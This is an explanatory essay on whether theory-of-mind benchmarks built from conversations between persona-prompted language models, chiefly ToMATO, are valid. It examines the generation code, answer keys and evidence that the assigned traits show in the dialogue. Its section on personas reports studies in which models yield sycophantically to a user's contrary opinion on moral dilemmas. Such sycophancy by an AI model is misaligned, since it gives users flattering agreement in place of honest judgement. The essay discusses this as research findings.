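# Are conversations between language models with assigned personalities valid tests of social reasoning?

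## What do these tests measure, and what would make them valid?

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, intend, want, feel or know. Psychologists have studied it in apes and young children since the 1970s. More recently, computer scientists have looked for it in language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually by giving a model a short story or conversation and asking what somebody in it thinks or feels. In some of these tests, two language models, called the generator models, produce the conversation. Each receives a description of a character, including its personality, and plays that character. Another model, the test-taking model, then reads the conversation and answers questions about it. The main example is *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025), which has about 5,400 multiple-choice questions on 753 conversations between characters with different personalities.

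A score on such a test is only a percentage of matching answers. Interpretations of it range from modest (this model can work out what a fictional speaker was thinking) to ambitious (this model will cope with real people of every temperament). Judging between them requires some terms from psychology and the theory of testing.

### Theory of mind and false belief

Leslie (1994) credits David Premack and Guy Woodruff with coining the term "theory of mind" in 1978 for the ability to predict, explain and interpret behaviour in terms of mental states. The standard test in children is the Sally-Anne task. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted it from a puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes away. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look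 when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally wants the marble and believes it is where she left it. Leslie (2000) explains that Anne's tampering has made that belief false. Children answer correctly by about the age of four.

The test depends on Sally's belief being false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by reporting where it is, without considering what Sally believes. But Bloom and German (2000) point out that the task is still difficult for a child who already understands that beliefs can be false, since the child also has to follow what two characters do. A child who fails may therefore understand false beliefs but struggle with the task's other demands.

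Language models now pass theory-of-mind tests, so the worry is that they may pass without having theory of mind. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined how an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, does the task. One group of components in its middle layers tracks a mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world, and a separate group in later layers retrieves the answer. The comparison tasks, which included false photographs (photographs of scenes that have since changed), suggest that the first group is not specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also runs computations specific to belief. On this evidence, a pass shows that a model can keep an outdated representation separate from the current facts, an ability that theory of mind requires but that other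 tasks require too.

A first-order mental state is what A thinks or feels, such as Sally's belief about the marble. A second-order state is what B thinks A thinks or feels. Children master questions about second-order beliefs roughly two years after questions about first-order ones. Shinoda and colleagues apply both levels to beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. They use "false belief" more narrowly than the Sally-Anne literature does, to mean B's wrong belief about A's mental state. In their example, Bob thinks Alice feels relieved when she feels frustrated.

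That change makes it harder to establish that a belief is false. Anyone who has followed the marble story can check that the marble is in the box. Whether Bob's belief is false depends on what Alice feels, and Alice is a character played by a language model. The test therefore needs some record of Alice's feelings to compare with Bob's belief.

### Personality and role-play

The personalities in these tests come from the Big Five, the most widely used scheme for describing how people differ. *PHAnToM* (Tan, Yeo and colleagues, 2024), drawing on the psychological literature, describes people high in openness as curious and imaginative, and people low in it as preferring routine. Conscientiousness runs from organised to spontaneous, extraversion from outgoing to reserved, agreeableness from compassionate to competitive, and neuroticism from anxious and moody to emotionally steady.

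In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, a founding paper of test theory, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) distinguished attributes that a person either has or lacks, such as amnesia, from attributes that a person has to some degree, such as cheerfulness. The Big Five traits are continuous dimensions, so they are of the second kind. The prompts in ToMATO treat them more like the first, since each character is either "open" or "closed", either "extraversive" or "introversive", and so on. Of the 32 possible combinations of these settings, or trait profiles, ToMATO contains 15, and none includes a moderate level of any trait.

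A language model role-plays when it produces text under a character description. A model told to be neurotic writes lines that fit a neurotic character, and the test does not depend on whether the model itself worries. Tan and colleagues distinguish personality, which is a person's enduring pattern of thought, feeling and behaviour, from a persona, which is a role that a model takes on.

A tester can assign a personality to the characters in a test or to the model taking it. In ToMATO, the characters have assigned personalities, and the model that reads about them does not. Tan and colleagues instead assigned personalities to the test-taking model. They put "Imagine you are someone that fits this description" and a personality description before existing theory-of-mind questions, then compared the model's scores with those it got without this preface. They tested five models, using the Big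 Five traits and the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy).

Some of the effects were large. Llama 2, a model from 2023, scored 54.6 with no personality when judging whether a character in a conversation could answer a given question. A Machiavellian description lowered that score by 33.0 points, and a neurotic one lowered it by 8.0. But the Machiavellian description raised the model's score by 6.3 on a related task, judging whether the character had access to the information. If the description had made the model worse at understanding others in general, both scores should have fallen, so it may instead have disrupted how the model handled one kind of question. Another model, Falcon, hardly changed on either task, but it may have ignored the role, because it gave much the same answers to a personality questionnaire whatever character it was assigned. All five models are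 now old, and the effects may not be the same size in newer ones.

The experiment provides evidence on whether a reader's persona changes how well that reader understands others. It doesn't directly address ToMATO's question of whether the same reader understands some characters better than others.

### From template stories to conversations

The first machine tests were Sally-Anne stories produced in bulk by a program that filled names, objects and containers into a template. The right answer followed logically from who had been in the room, and models could exploit this regularity. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that the makers of *ToMi*, a template test from 2019, created it after exposing such patterns in earlier tests. Another problem is that the classic stories may appear many times in a model's training data. Later test-makers had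 language models write some or all of the story.

FANToM, which Kim and colleagues published in 2023, replaced the story with a conversation, partly to reduce reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often texts mention them. A single model wrote all the speakers' lines, and characters joined and left, so each missed part of what the others said. ToMATO, published in January 2025, describes itself as the first such benchmark to use a conversation between two models. Each speaker lacks access to the other's goal, personality and private thoughts. Characters are therefore ignorant of what the other speaker keeps back, rather than of what was said while they were out of the room, which is closer to how people usually misunderstand each other. But ToMATO's answers aren't guaranteed to be correct, as a template's are, because no rule of logic determines what a speaker privately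 felt.

### Kinds of validity

Test theorists have argued since the 1950s about what it takes for a score to mean what its users think it means. Cronbach and Meehl distinguished several kinds of validity by the evidence each requires. To establish content validity, a tester defines a universe of items and shows that the test samples it systematically. To establish predictive validity, the tester correlates scores with an outcome measured later. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer cares about a test of manipulating blocks only if it predicts something else. Construct validity matters when no single outcome or agreed universe of items defines the quality being tested. Theory of mind is one such quality, so its testers must gather many kinds of evidence about which underlying attributes account for differences in scores.

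*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies these terms to AI benchmarks and adds ecological validity, the relevance of a test to real-world settings. A social reasoning benchmark could have good construct validity but poor ecological validity if it isolated the right ability under conditions that never occur outside the test.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick describes two ways construct validity can fail. A test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure, or something unrelated to that ability may affect the scores. For example, heavy reading demands make a history test harder for poor readers, and stray clues in the wording make a test easier for anyone who notices them.

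One criticism of theory-of-mind benchmarks is that they are too narrow. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports the argument that most of them measure only "literal" theory of mind, predicting behaviour from stated beliefs, and miss "functional" theory of mind, adapting to a partner. ToMATO's questions are harder than the literal kind because the model being tested must infer most of the beliefs, but it still only reads the conversations and never has to speak to anyone in them.

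The best recent evidence on how extraneous factors affect test results concerns benchmarks in general. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If the benchmarks measure what they are meant to, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. In a regression on the agreement between pairs of benchmarks, the coefficient for a shared scoring format was about twice that for a shared concept (0.275 and 0.138). BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did. This is probably because the correct answer is often that the passage does not give enough information, and a model can miss this through prejudice or poor reasoning.

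ToMATO is a multiple-choice reading test, so a similar result would not be surprising. Its ranking of models could reflect general skill at comprehension and eliminating wrong options. Ruling this out would require showing that ToMATO scores correlate more strongly with scores on other theory-of-mind tests, preferably in other formats, than with scores on ordinary reading tests.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. ToMATO is not unusual in using constructed tasks or items taken from language models. The review found that 40.7% of the benchmarks used constructed tasks, such as fictional conversations with questions about the speakers' beliefs (the review's own example), and that 31.2% took at least some items from language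 models.

### One test, several claims

Most measurement theorists would reject the question of whether ToMATO is simply valid or not. For Messick, validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and not to the test, and it comes in degrees. Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) turns this into a procedure in which testers write out the inferences that lead from the responses to the conclusion, then check whether each is plausible. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. A model's accuracy on olympiad problems is decent evidence that it can solve textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The further a conclusion goes beyond what the testers measured, the more evidence they need. A minority of theorists keep to the older view that a test either measures what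 it is meant to measure or does not. Even they would have to specify what ToMATO is meant to measure, and its makers give several answers.

Three claims need separate judgement.

1. The items are sound puzzles. Given the conversation, the answer that counts as correct is better supported than the other options, and a reader finds it by working out the character's state of mind.
2. The dialogues represent human social behaviour. What the characters say, conceal and misunderstand resembles what people do in comparable situations.
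3. Score gaps between personalities measure robustness. If a model does worse on questions about disagreeable characters, it is worse at understanding disagreeable characters, and perhaps disagreeable people.

A test does not have to resemble real life to support the puzzle claim. The Sally-Anne test of false belief, for example, used dolls. But the test must have an answer key that a careful reader could defend from the text, and answer options that do not give away the correct one.

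The claim about human behaviour depends on content and ecological validity, which should be judged by comparing the conversations with recorded human talk. The quality of the questions hardly matters here. Dialogue between two models may well be closer to real conversation than earlier test material was, as Shinoda and colleagues argue, but it can be more realistic than a templated story about marbles and still be very different from two people talking.

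The robustness claim needs the most support. Shinoda and colleagues conclude from their score gaps that models "lack robustness" to diverse personalities, and that this should improve before anyone relies on such models in real applications. Cronbach and Meehl accept differences between groups as evidence about a test if an understanding of the attribute predicts them, but their groups consist of people who take the test. The groups in ToMATO consist of characters the questions are about, so a gap is primarily a difference in difficulty between two sets of questions. An introvert who says little about feelings gives even a perceptive reader less to go on. Messick's irrelevant difficulty could therefore produce the whole gap, even if the model taking the test has no specific weakness with introverts. To rule this out, the questions about different personalities would have to be equally answerable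 from the text, and the trait would have to show in the dialogue. Extending the conclusion to real people also requires the claim about human behaviour. A decision about deployment needs further justification because, as Kane insists, validating an interpretation of a score does not validate a use of it.

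## How is a test made from two models talking?

How well ToMATO supports any of these claims depends partly on how Shinoda and colleagues produced its conversations and answers. They used language models instead of recording people and asking them what they were thinking, because models can already play an assigned personality and hold a conversation. They also give three reasons against using people: collecting such data is expensive, it raises privacy problems, and people's reports of their own mental states can be inaccurate. For the third reason, they cite a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson about verbal reports on mental processes. The idea of using models came from a debate in psychology over whether they can simulate human participants in experiments.

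Generating the data clearly deals with cost and privacy, but accuracy is less straightforward. A person who reports feeling calm may be misdescribing a real feeling, whereas a fictional character has only the feelings its author gives it. If a model writes that a character feels ashamed, only the rest of the text can contradict that. The makers of the test can therefore use the written thought as the correct answer, but it is correct only because they stipulate that it is.

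### Scenes and characters

ToMATO takes its scenes and characters from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier environment in which language models play characters with private goals, and judges score how well each one does, for instance at reaching its goal or keeping a secret. GPT-4 wrote the 90 scenarios and 40 characters, and the researchers checked them by hand. In one scenario, somebody is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer aims to pay $80, the seller aims to get $90, and neither knows the other's target.

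To vary the scenarios, Zhou and colleagues put samples from older datasets into GPT-4's prompts. ToMATO draws equally on eight sources. Social-Chem-101 and NormBank cover social norms, and SocialIQa covers common sense in social situations. Deal or No Deal and CraigslistBargain contain negotiations, PersuasionForGood contains attempts at persuasion, and in MutualFriends two people look for a friend they have in common. The eighth source is a set of handmade scenarios.

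Shinoda and colleagues write that they drew 160 scenarios, 20 from each source, and cast each one with five pairs of characters, for 800 conversations. They also write that they repeated each conversation for five kinds of mental state, which would make 4,000. Their released code instead lists 160 combinations of a scenario with a pair of characters and runs each combination five times, once for each kind of mental state, for a total of 800. This fits SOTOPIA better, since it has only 90 scenarios but matches each with five pairs, which gives 450 combinations to choose from.

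The difference matters for the robustness claim. Shinoda and colleagues describe the five pairs per scenario as a control, because the scene is less likely to explain a gap in scores if it stays the same while the characters change. But in the released code, the five conversations that are certain to share a scene also share their characters. Some of the 160 combinations may put different pairs into the same scenario, which would restore part of the control, but the code doesn't require this.

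The personalities also come from SOTOPIA. Shinoda and colleagues explain in a Japanese summary of the work that each character already has Big Five settings, and that the code turns each setting into an adjective. A character has the same personality, name, age and job in every conversation, so the test does not vary personality independently of the character's other attributes.

The traits are also correlated. In the list of 15 trait profiles, all five neurotic profiles are unconscientious, while eight of the ten emotionally stable profiles are conscientious. Comparing neurotic with stable characters therefore partly means comparing unconscientious with conscientious ones. Only the seven unconscientious profiles, five neurotic and two stable, can be used to separate the two traits.

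### The prompt

Before a conversation starts, the model playing each character receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. Shinoda and colleagues fill in the same template every time. It gives the name, age and occupation of the character and the partner, the scenario, and the character's own goal. One sentence lists the character's five personality adjectives. Under the remaining instructions, the model must write one sentence of thought in round brackets at each turn, then one or two sentences of speech in quotation marks, based on that thought. It must also vary its thoughts and speech from turn to turn.

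The template leaves out much of SOTOPIA's information about each character, including moral values, decision-making style and secrets. It also has no line for the relationship between the two speakers, so only the scenario can identify them as friends or relatives.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model that Meta released in 2024, plays both characters. Shinoda and colleagues chose it for its transparency and its good results on popular benchmarks. A commercial model might come with hidden instructions, and its owner might change or withdraw it, which would make the work hard to reproduce. The released code loads a single copy of Llama and switches it between two separate conversation histories, so both characters share the same training and habits of phrasing. This may make it easier for each to guess the other's thoughts than it is for two people.

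### Thoughts before speech

A model that has to think before speaking could write almost any thought in the brackets. To get a particular kind of mental state, Shinoda and colleagues use what they call Inner Speech prompting: they write the opening words of the thought and let the model continue. For example, if the model's turn begins with an opening bracket and "I feel", the model has to complete a statement about a feeling.

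The five kinds of mental state come from an inventory of seven that psychologists compiled from theory-of-mind measures for young children. Shinoda and colleagues dropped perceptions and non-literal communication because they need images or sound or are hard to put into words. The table shows the opening words for each kind and how many of its questions were kept in the finished test. Character A speaks first and character B replies.

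| Mental state | A's thought begins | B's thought begins | First-order questions | Second-order questions | Second-order questions on false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | I think | I think that he/she thinks | 551 | 558 | 237 |
| Intention | I will | I think that he/she will | 595 | 515 | 122 |
| Desire | I want | I think that he/she wants | 453 | 572 | 158 |
| Emotion | I feel | I think that he/she feels | 495 | 501 | 127 |
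| Knowledge | I know | I think that he/she knows | 582 | 579 | 162 |
| Total | | | 2,676 | 2,725 | 806 |

Each conversation deals with only one kind of mental state. In an emotion conversation, A records a feeling at every turn and B records a guess about A's feeling. In the released code, A always has the first-order thoughts and B always has the second-order ones. This makes false beliefs easy to look for, because A's stated mental state can be compared with B's guess at each turn. But there is no record of what B feels, or of what A thinks B feels.

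Shinoda and colleagues express the procedure in two lines, which in simpler notation are:

$$(u_i^A, m_i^A) \sim \pi_A(u, m \mid s_A, H_i, q_1)$$

$$(u_i^B, m_i^B) \sim \pi_B(u, m \mid s_B, H_i, u_i^A, q_2)$$

Here $u$ is an utterance, $m$ is a mental state written out as a thought, and $i$ is the turn number. $\pi_A$ is the model playing A, and $\sim$ means that the model draws its output at random according to the probabilities on the right. Those probabilities depend on everything after the vertical bar: A's system prompt $s_A$, the utterances from earlier turns $H_i$, and the opening words $q_1$ of a first-order thought. The line for B instead uses the opening words $q_2$ of a second-order thought, and it also includes A's latest utterance, $u_i^A$.

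The formula treats the thought and the utterance as a single draw, but the model writes from left to right and the thought comes first. If $h$ stands for everything after the bar, then

$$\pi_A(u, m \mid h) = \pi_A(m \mid h)\;\pi_A(u \mid m, h).$$

The model generates a thought from the conversation history, then an utterance from the history and that thought. The thought can therefore influence what the character says, unlike a comment added afterwards. The model taking the test has to infer the thought from the utterance. Several thoughts could lead to the same utterance, but the answer key contains only the one the first model happened to generate.

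### What each side has access to

Keeping the two characters' histories separate creates the information asymmetry. Each history includes that character's system prompt but not the other's, so neither character has the other's goal or personality. After each turn, the code deletes the character's thoughts, which are in round brackets, and passes only the spoken words to the partner. The code also lets each character keep its own earlier thoughts, though Shinoda and colleagues omit this from the formula.

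In SOTOPIA, Zhou and colleagues let family members, friends and romantic partners read each other's whole profile except the secrets, and let strangers read nothing. In ToMATO, strangers know each other's age and job, and old friends know no more about each other's personality than strangers do. This uniform rule probably helps produce misunderstandings, and Shinoda and colleagues did find more false beliefs when they hid this information. But it is odd for friends, who usually have some idea of each other's temperament.

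Each character speaks seven times, because Shinoda and colleagues found that longer conversations became repetitive. A fixed pair of greetings at the start brings the transcript to 16 lines.

The test-taking model receives a question, four options and the transcript without the characters' thoughts. It does not receive the scenario, the goals or the personality adjectives, so it can take a character's personality into account only if the personality shows in the dialogue. However, it sees the whole conversation, so when it answers a question about the third turn, it can use later turns that the characters had not yet reached, in which a character may reveal what was bothering them earlier.

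### From thoughts to questions

For every utterance, the code then fills in a question template such as "How does [name] feel when he says [utterance]?" For the right answer, it uses the thought that came just before the utterance, changing "I feel" to "He feels" and adjusting the other pronouns to match.

The code picks the three wrong options at random from the thoughts the same character had at other turns of the conversation. Shinoda and colleagues avoided writing wrong options specially because such options tend to differ from right ones in ways unrelated to the question. For example, they are often shorter, so a model can learn to choose the longest option. Thoughts by the same character in the same conversation have much the same length and style.

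This choice also changes what the questions measure, because every option was true of the character at some point, at least according to the generator model. The reader therefore has to work out which thought belongs to which moment, and a general grasp of the character is not enough. This is reasonable to test, since feelings change during a conversation. But some feelings last for several turns, so more than one option may describe the character correctly.

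With 14 utterances in each of 800 conversations, the procedure yields 11,200 candidate questions. Checks by human annotators and GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, reduced these to 5,401 questions on 753 conversations. The annotators and GPT-4o mini also compared B's guess with A's own thought at the same turn. The false-belief subset consists of the 806 questions, about 30% of the second-order ones, for which both the annotators and the model judged that B had at least partly misunderstood A.

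### The Liam and Ethan item

Shinoda and colleagues publish one example, from an emotion conversation between two friends, Liam and Ethan Johnson. They don't print either man's goal or personality, but the template shows what the rest of the prompt must have contained. Liam speaks first, so his thoughts begin "I feel". Ethan's system prompt includes an instruction to talk with Liam while thinking about Liam's emotion, and his thoughts begin "I think that he feels".

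Liam says Ethan has been distant lately. Ethan blames a busy time at the restaurant and some personal matters. When Liam presses him, Ethan admits that business is slow and he has fallen behind on some bills, but insists he will figure it out. Liam says Ethan won't manage it alone and offers to go through his finances with him. Ethan says he doesn't want to be a burden, but then accepts.

Before this last reply, the model had completed Ethan's thought about Liam. Ethan supposes that Liam feels concerned and annoyed, as if he had seen this coming and was exasperated not to have heard about it sooner. The code deleted the thought from the transcript, changed "I think" to "He thinks", and made it option C. The question is how Ethan thinks Liam feels when he makes this reply. The other options are guesses that Ethan made at other turns:

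- A: Liam is concerned and wants to help, but may worry about getting involved.
- B: Liam is determined and serious, and is taking charge.
- D: Liam feels warmth and friendship, and is happy to help.

Option C is plausible because somebody who is afraid of being a burden may well expect annoyance, and Liam has just been rather sharp with Ethan. But Liam has also told Ethan that he needs a plan and offered to help make one, which fits B at least as well. Option A fits nearly everything Liam has said. A careful reader could defend any of the three. Knowing Ethan's personality might help to decide between them, because an anxious man would be more likely to imagine that his friend is irritated. One item can't show how common this problem is, but Shinoda and colleagues chose this one as an illustration, and it had passed their checks.

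The automatic rewriting also adds a small case of Messick's irrelevant difficulty. Option C ends with Liam being "exasperated that he didn't come to him sooner", where "he" is Ethan and "him" is Liam. Ethan's original thought would have used "I" instead of "he", which would have made the meaning plain. Whenever two characters share a pronoun, the reader may have to work out who each pronoun refers to before considering what anyone thinks or feels.

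### Three other designs

Other recent tests also give their characters personalities or hidden states, but they get their answers in different ways. *OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses 696 narratives, with 23 questions on each. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote most of the narratives, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote 100 longer ones. In each story, one character moves an object and another may or may not notice, as in the Sally-Anne task, but the mover has a motive. Each character has one of three traits (considerate, inconsiderate or negativistic) and likes or dislikes the object.

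In their example, Amy is considerate and wrongly believes that Sam hates a rubber duck, so she puts it in her own backpack. Sam loves the duck and sees her take it, but doesn't know why, so the right answer to the question about his attitude is that he resents it. A reader who infers that Sam is pleased because Amy is considerate gets it wrong. Xu and colleagues deliberately gave some movers such mistaken beliefs so that readers could not simply infer the observer's attitude from the mover's trait. The story states the trait, and a good reader has to set it aside on these questions, whereas in ToMATO the trait is hidden and taking it into account should help.

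*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds its test, DynToM, in the reverse order to ToMATO. GPT-4-Turbo first plans what a character believes, feels, intends and does across five linked scenes, including what causes each change, and then writes dialogue to fit the plan. DynToM has 78,100 questions on 1,100 pairs of characters, and many of them are about how a state changes from one scene to the next. The character profiles include personality along with details such as education and occupation, but none of the question types is about personality.

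Planning has one advantage over ToMATO's method: annotators can check each dialogue against a plan and discard those that do not match. But a single model writes both characters knowing the plan, so a misunderstanding occurs only if the plan includes one, whereas misunderstandings in ToMATO arise unplanned. DynToM's wrong options may also be easier to rule out than ToMATO's. Both come from elsewhere in the same material, but a DynToM question about a belief can include an emotion or an intention among its options, which a model might eliminate by form alone.

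*Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (Liang and Nakamura, 2026) introduces SocialMindChange, which uses the same plan-first method with four characters in each scene. The test has 96,000 questions on 1,200 groups. The model being tested plays one character, who tries to change another's state of mind, for instance to make a discouraged person more hopeful without antagonising the rest of the group. The model has to choose what to say next, predict the effect on the others, explain why it works, and pick the best plan for all five scenes.

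This comes closer than ToMATO to testing whether a model can adapt to other people. But the model still chooses what to say from a list, although Liang and Nakamura describe it in their abstract as generating dialogue. The test counts a choice as best if it leads to the desired state in a plan that a language model wrote. No person or other model reacts to the choice.

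## Do the assigned personalities show in the dialogue?

The ToMATO test does not include the adjectives from a character's prompt. If those adjectives had no effect on the dialogue Llama wrote, "neurotic" and "stable" characters would differ only in their labels, and a gap in scores between the two groups would have nothing to do with neuroticism. Shinoda and colleagues checked in two ways whether the adjectives affected the dialogue.

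### Word counts and paired conversations

For the first check, they generated new conversations. They picked one scenario from each of SOTOPIA's eight sources and ran it with all 32 trait profiles for one of the two speakers. Half of these profiles have any given trait set to high, so a word that has nothing to do with the trait should occur with the high setting about half the time. If a word occurs $n$ times, and a share $\hat p$ of those occurrences come with the high setting, the test statistic is

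$$z = \frac{\hat p - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

and values beyond 1.96 in either direction are conventionally significant. Neurotic characters often had "worried" in their thoughts, and stable characters often had "happy". Other words went with particular traits in the speech as well as in the thoughts.

This design isolates the traits better than ToMATO does. It includes all 32 profiles, so no trait is correlated with another, whereas every neurotic character in ToMATO is also unconscientious. The result is good evidence that the adjectives influence Llama's choice of words, but not that the influence is large. For a word that occurs 1,000 times, a share of just over 53% is statistically significant, but no reader would notice so small a difference.

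The second check used pairs of conversations in which one character's prompt differed in a single trait. Judges said which version was more open, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable or neurotic, or answered "neither". Ten crowdworkers judged 15 pairs for each trait, and GPT-4o mini judged 80. The table shows how often they picked the version with the high setting. The percentages come from Shinoda and colleagues, and the 95% intervals are calculated from the number of pairs using Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

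| Trait | Human judges, 15 pairs | 95% interval | GPT-4o mini, 80 pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 86.7% | 62–96% | 75.0% | 65–83% |
| Conscientiousness | 60.0% | 36–80% | 67.5% | 57–77% |
| Extraversion | 80.0% | 55–93% | 72.5% | 62–81% |
| Agreeableness | 86.7% | 62–96% | 80.0% | 70–87% |
| Neuroticism | 73.3% | 48–89% | 82.5% | 73–89% |

The human sample is very small. The human figure for conscientiousness is nine of the 15 pairs, with an interval from little better than guessing among three options to 80%. The most and least visible traits are only four pairs apart, so the human data can't rank the traits. GPT-4o mini's larger sample gives narrower intervals, all above 50%, but it measures what a language model can detect rather than what people can.

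Shinoda and colleagues conclude that ToMATO can test robustness to personality as intended because the success rates exceed 60% for every trait, though the human rate for conscientiousness is exactly 60%. This conclusion is generous, because the judges had an easier task than the test-taking model. They compared two versions side by side, knew which trait to look for, and had a definition of it. Shinoda and colleagues also describe the comparison as covering the characters' thoughts, and a character who thinks "I feel worried" may not say so aloud. The evidence is weakest for conscientiousness, though models' scores differ with it about as much as with any other trait.

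The adjectives do have a detectable effect, probably for all five traits. A better check would have judges read one conversation at a time, without the thoughts, and rate the character.

### Recognising a trait and behaving accordingly

Even a perfect success rate would not show that the characters behave like people with those traits. A model with "neurotic" in its prompt can satisfy a judge by writing "worried" a lot, because the judge's definition of neuroticism mentions anxiety. This shows that the model and the judge use the word "neurotic" in the same way, but the test never compares the dialogue with how neurotic people behave.

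In *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) gave GPT-3.5 personality profiles and asked it to write personal stories without mentioning its traits. Some stories still included phrases like "as an extrovert, I am".

A model's behavior is more informative when nobody has named the trait. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave an agreeable persona to 12 instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow instructions and be helpful. They measured each model's answers to a Big Five questionnaire and its sycophancy, which goes with agreeableness in people. To test sycophancy, they had the model answer a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer, then showed it the dilemma again after a user's contrary opinion. A sycophantic model switched to the user's side.

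Han and colleagues then used logistic regression to test how well each measure predicted whether a model had the agreeable persona or a default one. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds of the agreeable persona by about 52 ($\beta = 3.95$). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03 ($\beta = 0.03$, $p = 0.67$). With the agreeable persona, the models described themselves as far more agreeable but gave way to the user about as often as with the default one.

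The sycophancy result varied somewhat with the wording of the persona. Across three versions of the prompt, $\beta$ ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and one of the three effects was significant. For self-reports, it ranged from 3.6 to 4.4. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that a persona high in self-control changed the models' questionnaire answers but did not reliably change how much risk they took in a card game.

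Big Five scores may predict models' behaviour poorly partly because the traits are so broad. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up with 11 models, that even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with specific behaviours above about 0.20. They compared Big Five questions with questions about specific intentions, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in the coming game. When the questions and the task came in the same conversation, stated intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across tasks on risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is about as high as in people. The best Big Five correlations on the same tasks were 0.06 to 0.07.

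But the link often depended on the model's questionnaire answers still being in its context. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Persona prompts made the self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but behaviour still did not match them. ToMATO's characters have their own thoughts in context when they speak, so the thoughts probably guide the speech much more reliably than the adjectives do.

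*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026), however, offers ToMATO modest support. Its experiments induced traits by altering a model's internal activations instead of its prompt. In 14 of 19 comparisons, the traits changed benchmark performance in the direction that human psychology predicts. Openness and conscientiousness each did so on seven of eight benchmarks, which would account for all 14. The support is only modest because the experiments tested ability rather than social behaviour, and ToMATO assigns traits through adjectives in a prompt.

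A better defense of ToMATO is that the test is about dialogue, so the traits need to appear in what the characters say, and it doesn't matter whether the same model would be sycophantic in some other task. Prompted traits do appear in generated text. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) set each trait at nine levels, using 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". They then had the simulated characters write social media posts. The posts reflected the intended levels well in all four models tested this way, including GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

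This reply is enough to defend the claim that ToMATO's items are sound puzzles, but it is weaker support for the robustness claim, because a conversation consists of actions as well as word choices. One would expect an agreeable buyer to give way sooner in the haggling over the antique chair, but giving way under pressure is the behaviour that Han and colleagues' persona failed to change. Nobody has checked whether Llama's agreeable buyers in ToMATO bargain as hard as its disagreeable ones and merely thank the seller more often. If they do, the trait affects their wording but not their behaviour.

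### Roles and styles

Other parts of a prompt can also make a character seem to have a personality. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) varied one speaker's trait, role and style in conversations between two copies of GPT-5.2. The speaker had either one high Big Five trait or no specified trait. Its role was chat partner, salesperson in an electronics shop, or customer there, and it was told to be emotional, told to be rational, or given neither instruction. There were 20 dialogues for each of the 54 combinations, in both English and Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how strongly the speaker expressed each trait on a five-point scale.

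The table shows roughly what share of the variation in ratings each factor explained in the English dialogues. The rest came from combinations of factors and from differences between dialogues with the same prompt.

| Trait the judge rated | Trait in the prompt | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
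| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

Asking for a neurotic character worked very well. Asking for a conscientious one affected perceived conscientiousness much less than asking for a rational style, which raised it even when the prompt named no trait. The salesperson role made characters with different traits seem alike, except for neurotic ones.

Many of ToMATO's scenarios involve bargaining and persuasion, where a goal constrains what a character can say, so some of its personalities may barely show. A scenario could also create differences that look like personality, such as a businesslike one that makes a character seem conscientious. Having to begin every thought with "I feel" probably also puts some pressure on a character to be emotional, and in Nagao and colleagues' English dialogues an emotional style made characters seem more neurotic and less conscientious.

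No human rated these dialogues, and a second model's ratings agreed with Gemini's much better for neuroticism ($r = 0.90$) than for agreeableness ($r = 0.50$). The study also set only one trait at a time, always to high, whereas a ToMATO prompt sets all five. The exact percentages may not apply to ToMATO, but a trait in the prompt seems to be only one influence on the personality a reader perceives.

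### Are the traits exaggerated?

People's personalities show in how they behave and talk. *‘Personality in Its Natural Habitat’ Revisited* (Tackman, Baranski and colleagues, 2020) analysed recordings from 462 people who wore an audio recorder for two to six days. Several of the behaviours that went with each trait were ones the trait's definition would suggest.

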